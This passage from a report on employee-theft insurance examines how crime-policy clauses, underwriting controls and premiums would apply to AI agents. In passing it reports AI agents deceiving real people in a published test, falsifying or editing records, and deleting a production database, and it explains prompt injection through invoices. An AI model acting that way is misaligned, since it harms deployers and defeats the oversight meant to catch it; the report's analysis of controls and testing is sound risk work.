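Under the ISO form, coverage for an employee ends when a "designated person" or anyone in the human resources department learns of the employee's dishonest act. Designated persons include the insurance risk manager, partners, directors, officers and the highest-ranking employee at each site. The knowledge of someone colluding with the thief does not count. Where several companies share a policy, a designated person's knowledge at one company counts as knowledge at all of them, so an employee's coverage can end across the whole group when a site manager at one subsidiary learns of the act.

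Before the 2022 edition, the form's coverage depended on discovery by "you", a vaguer term, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. IRMI considers the switch to designated persons perhaps the most important change in the revision. Stein, who represents policyholders, had recommended something similar in *The Termination Provision in Fidelity Insurance Policies* (2012). Under that proposal, the termination clause would depend on what named people or departments knew, so that a large company would not lose coverage because of something a junior or remote employee knew.

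Courts have disagreed about whether a termination clause applies to dishonesty the insured knew about before the policy began. Waupaca Northwoods filed a claim for supplies and inventory that it said a plant manager had stolen. Its insurer, Travelers, found that an earlier employer had dismissed him in 1998 for using company assets for himself. His supervisor there had since become a vice president at Waupaca and allegedly knew about it. Travelers argued that the termination clause exists to stop companies from insuring losses they can predict and prevent. But the clause ended coverage "as soon as" a manager became aware of dishonesty, and the court took this to mean becoming aware after the policy began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Termination of Coverage Based on Knowledge of Prior Crimes is the Issue* (2011). The result would probably have been the opposite under the ISO form,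 because it separately excludes dishonesty that the insured learned of before the policy period.

### Softer terms, and bonds for people with records

Under some policies, minor dishonesty does not count. Waupaca's clause applied only to acts involving more than $1,000. Under an endorsement to Canton's policy, a dishonest act committed before the town hired the employee counts only if it involved a loss of at least $25,000. The endorsement sets no minimum for acts after hiring.

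Another endorsement, in Zurich's *Common Policy Declarations* for the State of Ohio, adds coverage for employees who fail to perform their duties faithfully. It also changes the termination clause so that coverage ends only when the state learns of an act that would itself be a covered loss. Under that clause, forgeries that caused no loss, like those the bank's president found in 2001, would probably not end coverage. But a failure of duty that caused a loss could end it, even if the employee had been honest.

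Insurers can also exclude a named person or a class of people while covering the rest of the staff, which makes the excluded people hard to employ in jobs that involve money. The US Federal Bonding Program exists to help them. The State of Oklahoma's *Federal Bonding* page describes free bonds of $5,000 to $25,000, with no deductible, for job applicants whom commercial insurers consider unbondable. The bonds cover the first six months of employment, after which the employer may buy more coverage.

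The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Bonding Program* page reports 70,000 bonds since the program began and a "99% success rate, with only 1% of claims processed". According to the Federal Bonding Program's *Program Background* page, the 1% is the share of bonds that employers activated, not the share of claims that the program paid. Even if each of those roughly 700 bonds paid its full $5,000, the average cost would be $50 per bond issued.

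The low rate is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. FPPF's controller stole for almost fourteen years before anyone noticed, and a six-month bond would miss most thefts that take that long to find. Employers who use the program also know they are taking a risk and may watch these workers closely, and the figures include no theft rate for other new employees. Still, they show that an insurer can cover people with known records if it keeps the amount small and the period short.

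### Whether published model tests count as knowledge of dishonesty

If an endorsement listed an AI agent as an employee and left the termination clause unchanged, anyone applying the clause to the agent would have to rely on its wording, because the court decisions on it concern people and firms.

Model providers publish tests in which their models deceive people or break rules. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5's behavior in the AISI test, for example, describes severe dishonesty, which would probably count as a dishonest act under the courts' broad definition. An agent that invents people to pressure a software maintainer shows a disposition to lie at least as clearly as Barksdale did. The agents in the AISI test targeted real people, so a deployer could not object that a model in a simulated test deceives nobody, though that objection is fair for many published tests.

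An AI agent could therefore hardly commit theft as the policy form defines it, but it could easily commit a dishonest act that ended its coverage. The difference between the two definitions matters less for human employees, because those who steal usually also lie about it.

For coverage to end, a designated person at the deployer must also have learned of the act. A chief technology officer is a designated person, but an engineer who reads the provider's test report is not. A company could therefore keep its coverage by making sure that no officer reads the safety reports on the models it uses. An insurer should not want to encourage this, and could avoid it by requiring the reports with the application and agreeing that nothing disclosed in them ends coverage.

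Identifying which "employee" committed the act is harder. If the employee is the model, a single published test showing misconduct could end coverage for every deployer that uses it. A New York Appellate Division decision, *Starr Ins. Holdings, Inc. v United States Specialty Ins. Co* (2020), gives this reading some support. Starr, an insurance group, claimed under a fidelity bond for money it said an outside warranty firm had taken. The court assumed that the whole firm was one employee. Coverage for the firm had ended once Starr knew that more than $740,000 was missing from its claims account, regardless of who at the firm was responsible. Applying this approach to models would leave few deployers with coverage, because Järviniemi and colleagues found behavior like Mythos 5's in other providers' models.

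If a policy treats each version of a model as a separate employee, each update would start with a clean record. That is too generous when the new version behaves like the old one, and providers release updates often.

The employee could also be the individual deployment, meaning the agent that works for one business with that business's credentials and instructions. Only misconduct while working for that business would then count. This reading fits the clause's purpose best, because a deployer can shut down its own misbehaving agent but cannot prevent deception in someone else's laboratory. However, it leaves out useful evidence, since a deployer that has read about a model's deception can still choose a different model, much as an employer can decline to hire someone with a record.

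Whether replacing the model restores coverage depends on how the policy identifies the agent. When an employer dismisses a thief and hires someone else, the new employee has no connection to the old one's conduct. A deployer, however, can replace the model and keep everything else, including the login, instructions and permissions. If the policy lists the agent by model version, the replacement counts as a new employee and coverage starts again. If it lists the agent by its job, coverage remains terminated. Restoring coverage makes sense when the model was the problem, but much less sense after an incident like the one at PocketOS, where the access token had excessive permissions and a new model would have received the same token.

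Immediate termination can also leave a deployer without coverage while it shuts down an agent. A company can suspend a clerk the same afternoon, but a deployer may need hours to stop every copy of an agent safely. Close monitoring makes this worse, because agents probably break small rules far more often than employers catch clerks lying. A deployer that reads its logs carefully would keep finding violations that had ended its coverage.

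### One employee's thefts as one occurrence

A crime policy can set different limits for different kinds of loss. Canton's policy paid up to $500,000 for employee theft but only $10,000 for destruction of electronic data or computer programs, the kind of loss that the Replit and PocketOS agents caused. Each limit applies per occurrence, so the payment depends on how many occurrences the loss counts as under the policy.

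The ISO form treats all of one employee's thefts as a single occurrence, whether they took place before or during the policy period. Thefts by several employees working together also form one occurrence, but two clerks who steal separately cause two, each with its own limit and deductible. A government employer can instead choose "per employee" coverage, which counts each employee separately even in a conspiracy.

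Grouping thefts into one occurrence often helps the employer, who then pays the deductible only once. In PropertyCasualty360's *"Occurrence" Definition in Crime Coverage* (2008), a subscriber describes an insurer that wanted to apply the deductible to each theft because the thefts had happened on different dates. The columnist's reply cites a North Carolina case in which an employee had altered or forged about 24 checks and the court found one occurrence.

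Property insurance shows what can happen without such a definition. In *Eott Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance* (California Court of Appeal, 1996), tanker drivers had disconnected fuel meters and stolen diesel on 653 occasions. The thefts totaled $1.5 million, about $2,300 each, and the policy had a $100,000 deductible per occurrence. The trial court counted 653 occurrences, so the insurer owed nothing. The appeals court reversed, holding that an organized scheme would be a single occurrence because a policyholder would expect to pay one deductible for claims "all due to the same cause or a related cause".

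A Florida fuel company lost a very similar case. A wrong setting on its pumps let drivers take up to 100 gallons more than their limit without paying, and some drivers exploited the error for about a year. In *Port Consolidated, Inc. v. International Insurance Company of Hannover, PLC* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit treated each theft as a separate occurrence because the immediate cause of each loss was a driver taking fuel. No theft was worth more than $400 and the deductible was $1,000, so the insurer paid nothing. The policy's employee dishonesty section counted a series of acts as one occurrence, but the court refused to apply that definition to the rest of the policy.

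Even the same court can count occurrences differently in different cases. In November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit ruled that the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, was one occurrence, so the sheriff's office had to pay only one self-insured retention, which works much like a deductible (Insurance Law Alert's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Parkland Mass Shooting Constitutes A Single "Occurrence"* (2025)). An insurer that covered AI agents without defining an occurrence would leave a court to decide the size of its largest claims.

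### An example with 200 copies

Suppose a deployer runs 200 copies of one payment agent, and each copy sends $20,000 to the wrong account. The total loss is $4 million. The policy covers the loss, with a limit of $1 million and a deductible of $50,000 for each occurrence. If X is the loss from one occurrence, D the deductible and L the limit, the insurer pays:

payment = min(L, max(0, X − D))

If all 200 copies count as one occurrence, X is $4 million. The loss above the deductible is $3.95 million, but the limit caps the payment at $1 million. If each copy is its own occurrence, X is $20,000, which is below the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing. A policy could also group the copies by department. The table assumes ten departments with 20 copies each.

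| How the policy counts the copies | Loss per occurrence | Insurer pays | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One occurrence | $4,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Ten occurrences, one per department | $400,000 | $3,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 200 occurrences, one per copy | $20,000 | $0 | $4,000,000 |

The insurer pays most under the middle count, because each department's loss is well above the deductible and well below the limit. The deployer cannot know in advance which count will give it the largest payment. If each copy misdirected $60,000, the insurer would pay $2 million if the copies were counted separately and still $1 million if they were counted as a single occurrence. The two payments would be equal if each copy misdirected $55,000.

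Under the ISO definition, the result depends on whether the copies count as one employee. The endorsement for outside agents, which counts an agent and all its staff as one employee, suggests they do. If a court treated them as 200 employees, the deployer would need to show collusion to combine the losses. Copies that make the same mistake without communicating have not colluded in any ordinary sense. Their shared defect resembles the wrong pump setting in Florida, where the company recovered nothing, more than the organized scheme alleged in California.

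If the copies count as one employee, the insurer reaches its limit with the 53rd copy, and the deployer bears the full loss from the other 147.

### Rewriting the clauses for AI agents

The exclusion for owners would work without changes. An owner who tells an AI agent to empty the company's account has committed the theft personally, using the agent as a tool. The trading exclusion would also work, and insurers have a stronger reason to keep it because an AI agent can place trades faster than anyone can review them. A business that uses an agent to manage its investments would need other insurance. The exclusion for indirect loss can stay too, although $5,000 for accountants would cover little of the cost of reconstructing what 200 copies of an agent did.

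The inventory exclusion is mostly unnecessary for agents that only make payments, because each payment leaves a record. An insurer might still want a version of it for claims based on samples. Suppose a deployer checks a sample of its agent's payments, finds that 2% were misdirected, and claims 2% of everything the agent paid out. Like a stock count, that estimate shows that money is probably missing but doesn't prove which payments the agent misdirected.

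A policy for AI agents should leave out the form's automatic coverage for new employees. That coverage lets an employer hire staff during the year without telling the insurer or paying more, which is convenient when it adds a few clerks, but the same term would let a deployer add a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon.

The definition of an occurrence and both clauses on known dishonesty need rewriting. An insurer could count all losses from copies of one listed agent as a single occurrence and set the limit according to how many copies may run at once. It could count only unauthorized acts above a stated amount in the deployer's own service as known dishonesty, and disregard the published tests it reviewed before the policy began. Such an act would end coverage for the agent after a short period for shutting it down safely. To restore coverage, the deployer would have to show what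 it had changed in both the model and its permissions. The insurer could start the repaired agent on a low limit for six months, as the Federal Bonding Program does for people whom other insurers turn away.

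## The controls insurers require

Before an insurer quotes for a crime policy, it asks about the applicant's internal controls over money, the procedures that make it hard for one employee to steal or to hide a theft for long. Some of the answers become terms of the policy, and an employer that described its controls wrongly may find after a theft that it has no coverage.

### What a crime underwriter asks

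Hamilton's *Commercial Crime Application* (2026) consists mostly of yes-or-no questions. The insurer asks whether the applicant divides its accounting work so that nobody can complete a payment alone. This separation of duties blocks the simplest kind of embezzlement, in which one clerk invents a bill, approves it and pays it. Clay City would have had to answer no, because one official controlled the whole process.

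Hamilton also asks whether one employee enters each wire transfer and two others, including at least one executive, approve it. A clerk who wanted to wire money to a personal account would then have to deceive or recruit two colleagues. The rule also helps when an outsider posing as the company's president fools the clerk, because two more people could notice the fraud.

Bank reconciliation compares the company's books with the bank's statements. It reveals payments that were never recorded and checks that were altered after they were recorded, but only once the bank has paid them. Hamilton wants it done monthly by a person who doesn't handle deposits, sign checks or have access to signature stamps, because a thief who reconciles the accounts can explain away any differences.

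Several questions concern vendors, the businesses that supply the applicant. An employee can set up a company that exists only on paper and bill the employer through it. To block this, Hamilton asks whether someone other than the person requesting a vendor checks that it exists and who owns it. Hamilton also asks whether the people who change vendor records are barred from making payments, so that a clerk can't replace a supplier's bank details with their own and then send the money. In New Zealand, Chubb's *Elite Commercial Crime Proposal Form* includes a question about matching each invoice to a purchase order and a receiving report, which catches bills for goods that never arrived.

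Audits are a less reliable way to catch fraud. Hamilton asks whether outside auditors have found material weaknesses in the applicant's controls, and how many people work in internal audit. An auditor may uncover fraud by asking for the paperwork behind a payment and finding that there is none. But the *Fidelity Guarantee guidance note* from Ecclesiastical, a British insurer, warns that an annual audit may miss internal fraud and describes it mainly as an extra deterrent.

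Criminal background checks keep out some people who have stolen before, and Hamilton also asks about credit checks for staff with access to cash, which may show who is under financial pressure. For existing employees, Ecclesiastical recommends that finance staff take at least 14 consecutive days of leave while someone else checks their work. Some thefts need constant attention to stay hidden, for example when a clerk uses one customer's payment to cover money stolen from another, and these tend to be discovered while the clerk is away.

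### How a control becomes part of the contract

Sometimes an applicant must show that a control exists before getting a quotation. Intact Insurance's *Crime Coverage New Business Application* (2024), used in Canada, requires an external audit report on internal controls, among other documents. Hamilton reserves the right to change or withdraw a quotation if the applicant's answers change before the policy begins. Ecclesiastical acknowledges that small organizations may not have enough staff to meet an insurer's minimum requirements.

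Insurers can also offer a discount to customers who adopt a control. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance for strong security, and premium differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance, based on engineers' safety reports. They want AI insurers to do the same. But customers can still decline the control, and the discount may be too small to change their minds. A 25% discount on a $10,000 annual premium saves $2,500, which would not pay for a person to review an agent's payments.

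An employer's answers can also decide whether it has coverage at all. Hamilton's applicants warrant that their answers are true and complete and omit no material facts. A warranty is a stricter promise than a representation, which is a statement of fact. Traditionally, even a trivial breach of warranty defeated coverage, while a false representation usually does so only if it mattered to the insurer's decision.

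In *Bloedow v. Nitschke* (1941), a group of Wisconsin farmers lost their coverage over an answer about controls. George Nitschke made cheese from their milk, sold it and paid them the proceeds less two cents a pound. The farmers had a fidelity bond on him from 1932. To get it, their two trustees had signed a questionnaire without reading it. Someone had already typed the answers, and a clerk at the insurer's local agency showed the trustees where to sign. One answer said they would inspect and audit Nitschke's accounts at least once a month.

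Nobody inspected the accounts for more than seven years. Nitschke ran the cheese business, a fox farm and his household from one bank account, which was often overdrawn, and a call to the bank would have revealed this. He admitted the embezzlement, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the insurer owed nothing. Justice Fowler treated the answer on the questionnaire as a broken promise about future conduct rather than a false statement of existing fact, but this did not help the farmers. Their failure to read the questionnaire did not help them either, because nobody had misled them about its contents.

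A deployer could easily make the same mistake. Its software supplier might fill in the technical part of the application and state that an employee reviews the agent's logs every week, and an executive might then sign the application. If nobody does the reviews, the deployer is in the same position as the farmers.

British fidelity insurers traditionally made the applicant's "system of check" a continuing obligation. GA Insurance's *Fidelity Guarantee Proposal Form* (2021), from Kenya, still requires the applicant's declared system of check and supervision to "remain fully operative" throughout the policy, and it makes the applicant's answers the basis of the contract. An older policy, quoted in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Hearts of Oak Permanent Building Society v. Law Union & Rock Insurance* (1936), became void if the facts came to differ from the answers without the insurer's written consent.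 Such a term would be very harsh for an AI agent, because a model update could make an answer about the agent untrue overnight, perhaps before the deployer knew about it.

Britain has since softened the law. Under section 9 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer can no longer turn a business's answers into warranties by declaring them the basis of the contract. Section 11 covers terms meant to reduce a particular kind of loss. According to the official *Insurance Act 2015 Commentary on Sections*, an insurer should not refuse to pay because of a breach that could not have affected the loss that occurred.

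A British set of crime policy conditions, titled *Commercial Crime* and included in a college's papers in August 2024, similarly requires detailed controls, such as bank reconciliation every 30 days and a payroll check for fictitious employees every 90 days. The insurer refuses a claim if the insured broke a condition that is material to that claim. An employer that skipped its annual stock count could therefore still claim for a forged check, but probably not for stolen stock.

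Some policies reduce the payment instead of refusing it. One British employer with £5,000 of coverage lost around £12,000 to a former employee. The employer held no references for him, so the policy allowed the insurer, Covea, to cut the payment to 10%, and it paid £500. The employer complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, where an adjudicator recommended that Covea pay the rest.

A deployer's promises about its agent would work in the same ways. Suppose it promises that a person will approve every payment above $10,000, then switches the approval off during a busy week. Under the reasoning in *Bloedow*, it might lose all its coverage. Under the British conditions, it would lose a claim for an unapproved $50,000 payment but probably keep one for a $2,000 payment, which the promise didn't cover.

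### What the fraud examiners' figures can prove

Insurers ask about controls because they believe controls reduce losses. The best-known figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries. In an online survey, ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them.

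For each of 18 controls, ACFE compared the median loss at organizations that had the control when the fraud happened with the median loss at those that did not. Every control was associated with a lower median loss. The table lists five of them.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
| Proactive data monitoring and analysis | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% |
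| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| Employee support programs | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% |

In places, ACFE describes these large differences as reductions that the controls produced, but the result for codes of conduct gives reason to doubt this. A surprise audit can plausibly halve the size of a theft by ending it early. It is much harder to believe that a code of conduct does just as well, or that a counseling service cuts thefts by a third. Organizations with codes of conduct are probably better run in many ways, some of which limit theft. The same could be true of organizations with surprise audits.

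The size of the organization can't explain much of the difference in losses. Only 16% of organizations with fewer than 100 employees had surprise audits, against 52% of larger ones, but median losses were similar at organizations of every size, from $100,000 to $126,000. The thief's rank could explain more. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for employees below manager level, and a company whose owner is stealing may also be one where nobody reviews what management does.

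More fundamentally, the study includes only detected frauds and no organizations without a fraud, so it cannot show whether a control prevented any. Suppose that five employers without a control would lose $10,000, $20,000, $60,000, $200,000 and $400,000, a median of $60,000. If the control prevented only the three smallest thefts, the median of the remaining two would be $300,000, and a study of detected frauds would associate this useful control with losses five times as high. Undetected frauds can bias the comparison too. If surprise audits uncover small thefts that would otherwise stay hidden, they lower the median without preventing any large thefts.

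The figures on background checks have a similar gap. Employers had run a check on 64% of the perpetrators, and 88% of those checks had found nothing. These figures don't show how many thefts the checks prevented, because they cover only perpetrators, and anyone whom a check kept out of a job could not steal from that employer.

ACFE's list of 18 controls also leaves out several that Hamilton asks about, including separation of duties, dual approval, bank reconciliation and vendor checks. The closest evidence on these is the judgment of the examiners, who blamed a lack of internal controls in a third of cases and the override of existing controls in another 19%.

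A company with many branches could learn more about the effect of surprise audits by choosing at random which branches get them. Such experiments are much easier with AI agents. A deployer can run the same thousand test invoices through an agent with and without a control and compare the number of wrong payments, which no employer can do with its bookkeeper.

### Translating the controls to agents

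Insurers first need to change the questions they ask. Hamilton asks whether any "one person" can complete a transaction alone. At a company where an AI agent enters, approves and sends payments, no person can, so the company can truthfully answer that its duties are separate even though the control has disappeared. The British conditions have the same gap, because they require that no one "Employee" can complete a transfer. But Hamilton's applicants warrant that they have omitted no material facts, so a company that gave the literal answer and never mentioned its agent might still lose a claim.

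Hamilton also asks whether independent contractors follow the same control procedures as employees. Adding AI agents to that question would be a sensible start, but some controls depend on how people behave, so they change when software takes over the work.

Narrow permissions are the closest equivalent to separation of duties for an AI agent. An agent that enters invoices should not be able to add vendors, and an agent that sends payments should be able to pay only accounts on a list it can't edit. The bank or payment system can enforce these limits whatever the agent tries to do, so they are more dependable than written instructions. They are also better in one respect than dividing duties among employees, because a clerk may know a colleague's password. The PocketOS incident shows what can happen without such limits.

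Broad permissions are convenient, and businesses tend to add them whenever an agent gets stuck. A permission list that was narrow when the business applied for insurance may no longer be narrow six months later.

For an AI agent, dual approval becomes human approval above a threshold. Insurers already have a similar rule for machines. The British conditions let a computer sign checks, but someone must first examine the supporting documents, and any check above £25,000 needs at least one further manual signature. An underwriter could apply this rule to an agent with few changes, preferably applying the threshold to the total paid to each recipient as well as to each payment.

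Requiring human approval for payments above a threshold is limited by the approver's time. If an agent makes 2,000 payments a day and 5% are above the threshold, someone must review 100 payments. At five minutes each, that takes more than eight hours. A lower threshold covers more of the money but leaves less time for each decision, until the approver is approving payments without reading them. An underwriter should therefore ask how often approvers reject a payment. If they haven't rejected any in a year, the agent may be very reliable, or the approvers may have stopped checking.

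Another way to divide the work is to have one agent prepare a payment and a second agent compare it with the invoice before it goes out. With people, this works partly because they have different interests. A dishonest clerk has to find an accomplice, who may refuse and report the approach. Tips uncover more frauds than any other method in ACFE's data. A checker that runs on the same model as the first agent is much less independent. It may misread the invoice in the same way or accept the same bad justification for breaking a rule.

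The chance that a wrong payment gets through is:

P(wrong payment gets through) = P(agent errs) × P(checker misses it, given that the agent erred)

Suppose the agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong. If the checker catches 90% of those errors, one payment in 10,000 goes out wrong. If the agent and the checker run on the same model and the checker catches only 20% of the errors, eight in 10,000 go out wrong. The deployer might not know what share of the agent's errors the checker catches. A checker that catches 90% of the errors a tester invents can still miss many of the agent's, so the tester should use mistakes the agent has actually made.

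Using another provider's model for the checker should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because Järviniemi and colleagues found behavior like Mythos 5's in other providers' models. An ordinary program that compares the account number with the approved list doesn't share the model's failings and will catch every payment to an unknown account, though it can't assess whether an invoice is reasonable.

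Logs that the agent cannot alter serve the same purpose as bank reconciliation. For payments, the bank's statement already provides an independent record. For changes to files and databases, the deployer has to create one by recording each action in a separate system that the agent cannot access. Both the Replit agent and the agent in AISI's most serious run falsified or edited records, so insurers have an obvious reason to require such logs. Like reconciliation, logs can reveal a loss but not prevent it, and someone must read them.

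The crime application has no questions about backups, because stolen money cannot be restored from a copy. If an agent can delete data, a recent backup that it cannot reach may be more valuable than any of the controls above, and PocketOS did not have one.

Testing before deployment takes the place of background checks and references. The British conditions require references covering the previous two years for anyone handling money. A model provider's published tests are like a reference from a different job. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their safeguards, instructions and setting. The deployer therefore needs to test its own agent with the agent's actual permissions and typical tasks, and test it again after an update, though good results are only evidence of how the agent behaved in the test.

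Staged release resembles a probation period. The agent starts with small payments to a few suppliers, and the deployer extends its authority as its record grows. Employers do this informally with new bookkeepers. However, evidence of reliability builds up more slowly than it seems to. If an agent has made n payments without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 correct payments, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 wrong payments a year for an agent that makes 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the agent and its work stay the same, so the deployer can't simply add payments made after a model update to the earlier count.

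Mandatory leave also has a rough equivalent for AI agents. For two weeks a year, a deployer could give an agent's work to a different model or a person and compare the results. This would reveal less than a clerk's leave does, because an agent that makes a recurring mistake has no scheme that depends on its presence. The comparison might still reveal a supplier that only the usual agent pays.

### What an AI underwriter would ask

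Trout and colleagues propose questions written for agents from the start. An underwriter would ask whether the agent deals with customers or works internally, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it gets, and whether it works with other agents. They would also ask how open-ended its tasks are and whether it handles text, code, voice or other tools. From the answers, the underwriter can judge what could go wrong and how badly. An agent that trades for a brokerage is a very different risk from one that summarizes documents for a law firm, even if both have the same model and safeguards.

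Other questions concern technical controls, such as access settings, input and output filters, rate limits, and the ability to return to an earlier version. Underwriters would also want test results, incident logs and near-miss reports. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often people override the agent, which would help detect approvers who click without reviewing.

Insurers of AI agents think some of the most useful information is about who is responsible for managing AI risk, what powers those people have, and whether they can explain the main safeguards. Crime underwriters have less need to ask whether staff can explain the safeguards, because most accountants know why the person who signs checks should not reconcile the account. Fewer managers could explain the equivalent safeguards for an AI agent.

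They would expect such a person to know safeguards such as the "rule of two", under which an agent should have permission for at most two of three things: processing untrusted input, accessing non-public data, and communicating externally or making material internal changes. An agent that reads invoices from suppliers' emails, looks up their bank details and sends payments does all three. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice could reach both the data and the money. If a person has to release each payment, the agent has only the first two permissions.

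The rule guards only against hijacking, so an underwriter should not treat it as protection against other failures. An agent that never sees untrusted input satisfies the rule even if it can access and change private data. Such an agent could delete a production database without any attacker, as happened at PocketOS.

Trout and colleagues also doubt that any questionnaire is enough. They say that policyholders often answer incorrectly, through misunderstanding or on purpose, and that an annual form records only one moment. In surveys they cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that underwriters don't have complete information.

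Insurers want outsiders to test AI agents regularly. Standard benchmarks let an underwriter compare systems, but they are a poor guide to how one company's agent will behave. Performance evaluations measure how often the agent fails at the work it will actually do. In red teaming, testers try to make the agent misbehave, which helps the insurer estimate how bad a loss could be. Chaos testing introduces faults, such as corrupted output from one agent in a group, to find out whether the other agents contain the problem or spread it. An insurer would repeat performance evaluations or red teaming about every quarter, audit the full set of controls every year, and give the customer time between audits to fix what the auditors found.

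The case for testing controls, rather than relying only on an applicant's answers, is strong for AI agents. A company's rule on countersigning checks can stay the same for a decade, but an agent may run on a new model within months, and last year's answers then describe a different system. Tests also measure whether a control works. An applicant can truthfully say that its agent has a defense against prompt injection even if the defense fails half the time.

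Regular testing is expensive, and Trout and colleagues accept that it will be labor-intensive at first. They hope model providers will eventually share usage data with insurers, including how often an agent takes high-impact actions and whether human approval steps work as designed. With that data, an insurer could check a promise of monthly inspections, like the one in *Bloedow*, while the policy was still in force. Customers may be reluctant to give their insurer so much information about their business.

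### Certificates as evidence of control

Many deployers would rather show a certificate than answer dozens of questions. Trout and colleagues compare the available standards, and the table lists three. ISO here means the International Organization for Standardization, not the Insurance Services Office, which publishes the crime form.

| | ISO 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
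| Publisher | International Organization for Standardization | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company |
| First released | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Revised | Every few years | Every few years | Quarterly |
| Certificate available | Yes | No, it is voluntary guidance | Yes |
| Reliability testing | Required, with no set score | Recommended, with no set score | Required quarterly, with set scores |
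| Main subject | How an organization manages AI of any kind | Risks from AI of any kind | AI agents and similar systems in businesses |

An ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing AI, but an underwriter can learn little from it about whether the company's payment agent can reach an unapproved account. The NIST framework includes suggested technical controls, but nobody certifies compliance, so an insurer would have to take the company's word or pay for its own audit. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to the framework when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. That matters more for claims by outsiders than for a deployer's own losses.

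AIUC-1 comes closest to what an underwriter of agent misconduct needs. For example, it requires an agent to have specific safeguards against hallucinations (confident but false output) and to pass third-party tests for them. The NIST framework only recommends safeguards, and ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has technical controls as detailed as AIUC-1's, but it focuses on cybersecurity and sets no required test scores.

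Three of the people who wrote this comparison, including Trout, work for the company that publishes AIUC-1. They disclose this and say they used only the published text of each standard. They also say that AIUC-1 is rigid and burdensome, and that its changing requirements can be hard to keep up with. It has no controls for the model provider, so a certified agent could still fail because of a defect in its model. A company that earns money from both certificates and policies has reason to want a demanding test, because it pays the claims, but it also has reason to want many customers to pass.

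Insurers would most like to know whether certified agents cause smaller losses, but the loss data that Trout and colleagues offer come from older fields. One example comes from Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with electrical fires. In 1996 it introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous arcing, and the US electrical code began to require them in 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27%. The standard probably contributed, but wiring, appliances and houses also changed in many other ways over that period.

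Trout and colleagues' other example is cyber insurance. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios had ratios averaging 29% below the market's, and the gap between them and the worst quarter of insurers widened during the ransomware surge of 2020. Trout and colleagues partly attribute this to better selection of customers, required security controls and advice on preventing losses. But a loss ratio also falls when an insurer charges more, and an insurer that picks safer customers will have fewer claims even if its requirements change nothing. An insurer of AI agents could better measure whether requirements reduce losses by covering some deployers that narrowly passed a certification test and some that narrowly failed, then comparing their losses.

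## Setting the premium with and without a loss history

To price employee theft coverage, an insurer estimates what it will pay in claims for businesses like the applicant's, then adds its expenses and profit. An insurer of AI agents has almost no claims to base that estimate on, so researchers have proposed pricing the risk from test results or from records of what agents do.

### How insurers rate employee theft coverage

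A typical rating plan multiplies a base rate by several factors:

premium = base rate × limit factor × deductible factor × past-loss factor × controls factor

The base rate depends on the type of business and on how many employees have access to money. A jeweler pays more than an architect with the same number of staff because a jeweler's employees have more to steal. People who handle cash, sign checks or keep the books affect the rate most. At a haulage firm with 300 drivers and three bookkeepers, few people have the chance to embezzle.

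The limit and deductible factors reflect how much of each loss the insurer would pay. The underwriter can then raise the premium for a business that has had thefts and lower it for one with good controls. In October 2025, the broker WTW's *Insurance Marketplace Realities 2026* (2025) predicted flat rates overall but some upward pressure for customers with past losses. A few months later, WTW's *Fidelity and crime a look ahead to 2026* (2026) predicted flat pricing for customers with exemplary controls, including AI governance tools. In that market, good controls mainly help a customer avoid an increase rather than earn a discount.

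Insurers can base their rates on other insurers' claims as well as their own. Verisk's advisory loss costs draw on many insurers' experience, and the Surety & Fidelity Association of America (SFAA) compiles premium and loss statistics for its members, as its *Providing industry research to the public and our members* describes.

The number of employees would be a poor basis for pricing coverage for AI agents. If a company replaces eight of its ten accounts clerks with one agent, the number of people with access to money falls by 80%, but the company pays out as much as before. The lower count is right for coverage of human theft, since fewer people can steal. To price coverage for the agent, an insurer would need another measure, such as the amount the agent can pay out in a day.

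### A worked premium

Suppose a business has a 2% chance of an employee theft loss each year and buys a policy with a $1 million limit and a $50,000 deductible. If a loss happens, it is $30,000, $200,000 or $3 million, with the chances shown in the table. The last column is the insurer's payment multiplied by the yearly chance of a loss of that size.

| Size of loss | Share of losses | Insurer pays | Expected payment per year |
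|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| $200,000 | 25% | $150,000 | $750 |
| $3,000,000 | 5% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The expected payment is $1,750 a year. If 35% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the remaining 65% has to cover that payment:

premium = $1,750 / 0.65 ≈ $2,700

Halving the limit to $500,000 would cut the expected payment only to $1,250, because the insurer would still pay the same amount for each $200,000 loss. This is why extra coverage can be cheap, as it was for FPPF. Removing the deductible would raise the expected payment to $2,420.

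More than half of the expected payment comes from the $3 million loss, which happens to one such business in 1,000 each year. An insurer with 200 of these policies would expect to wait five years for one, and might conclude in the meantime that it was charging too much.

### What insurers actually pay out

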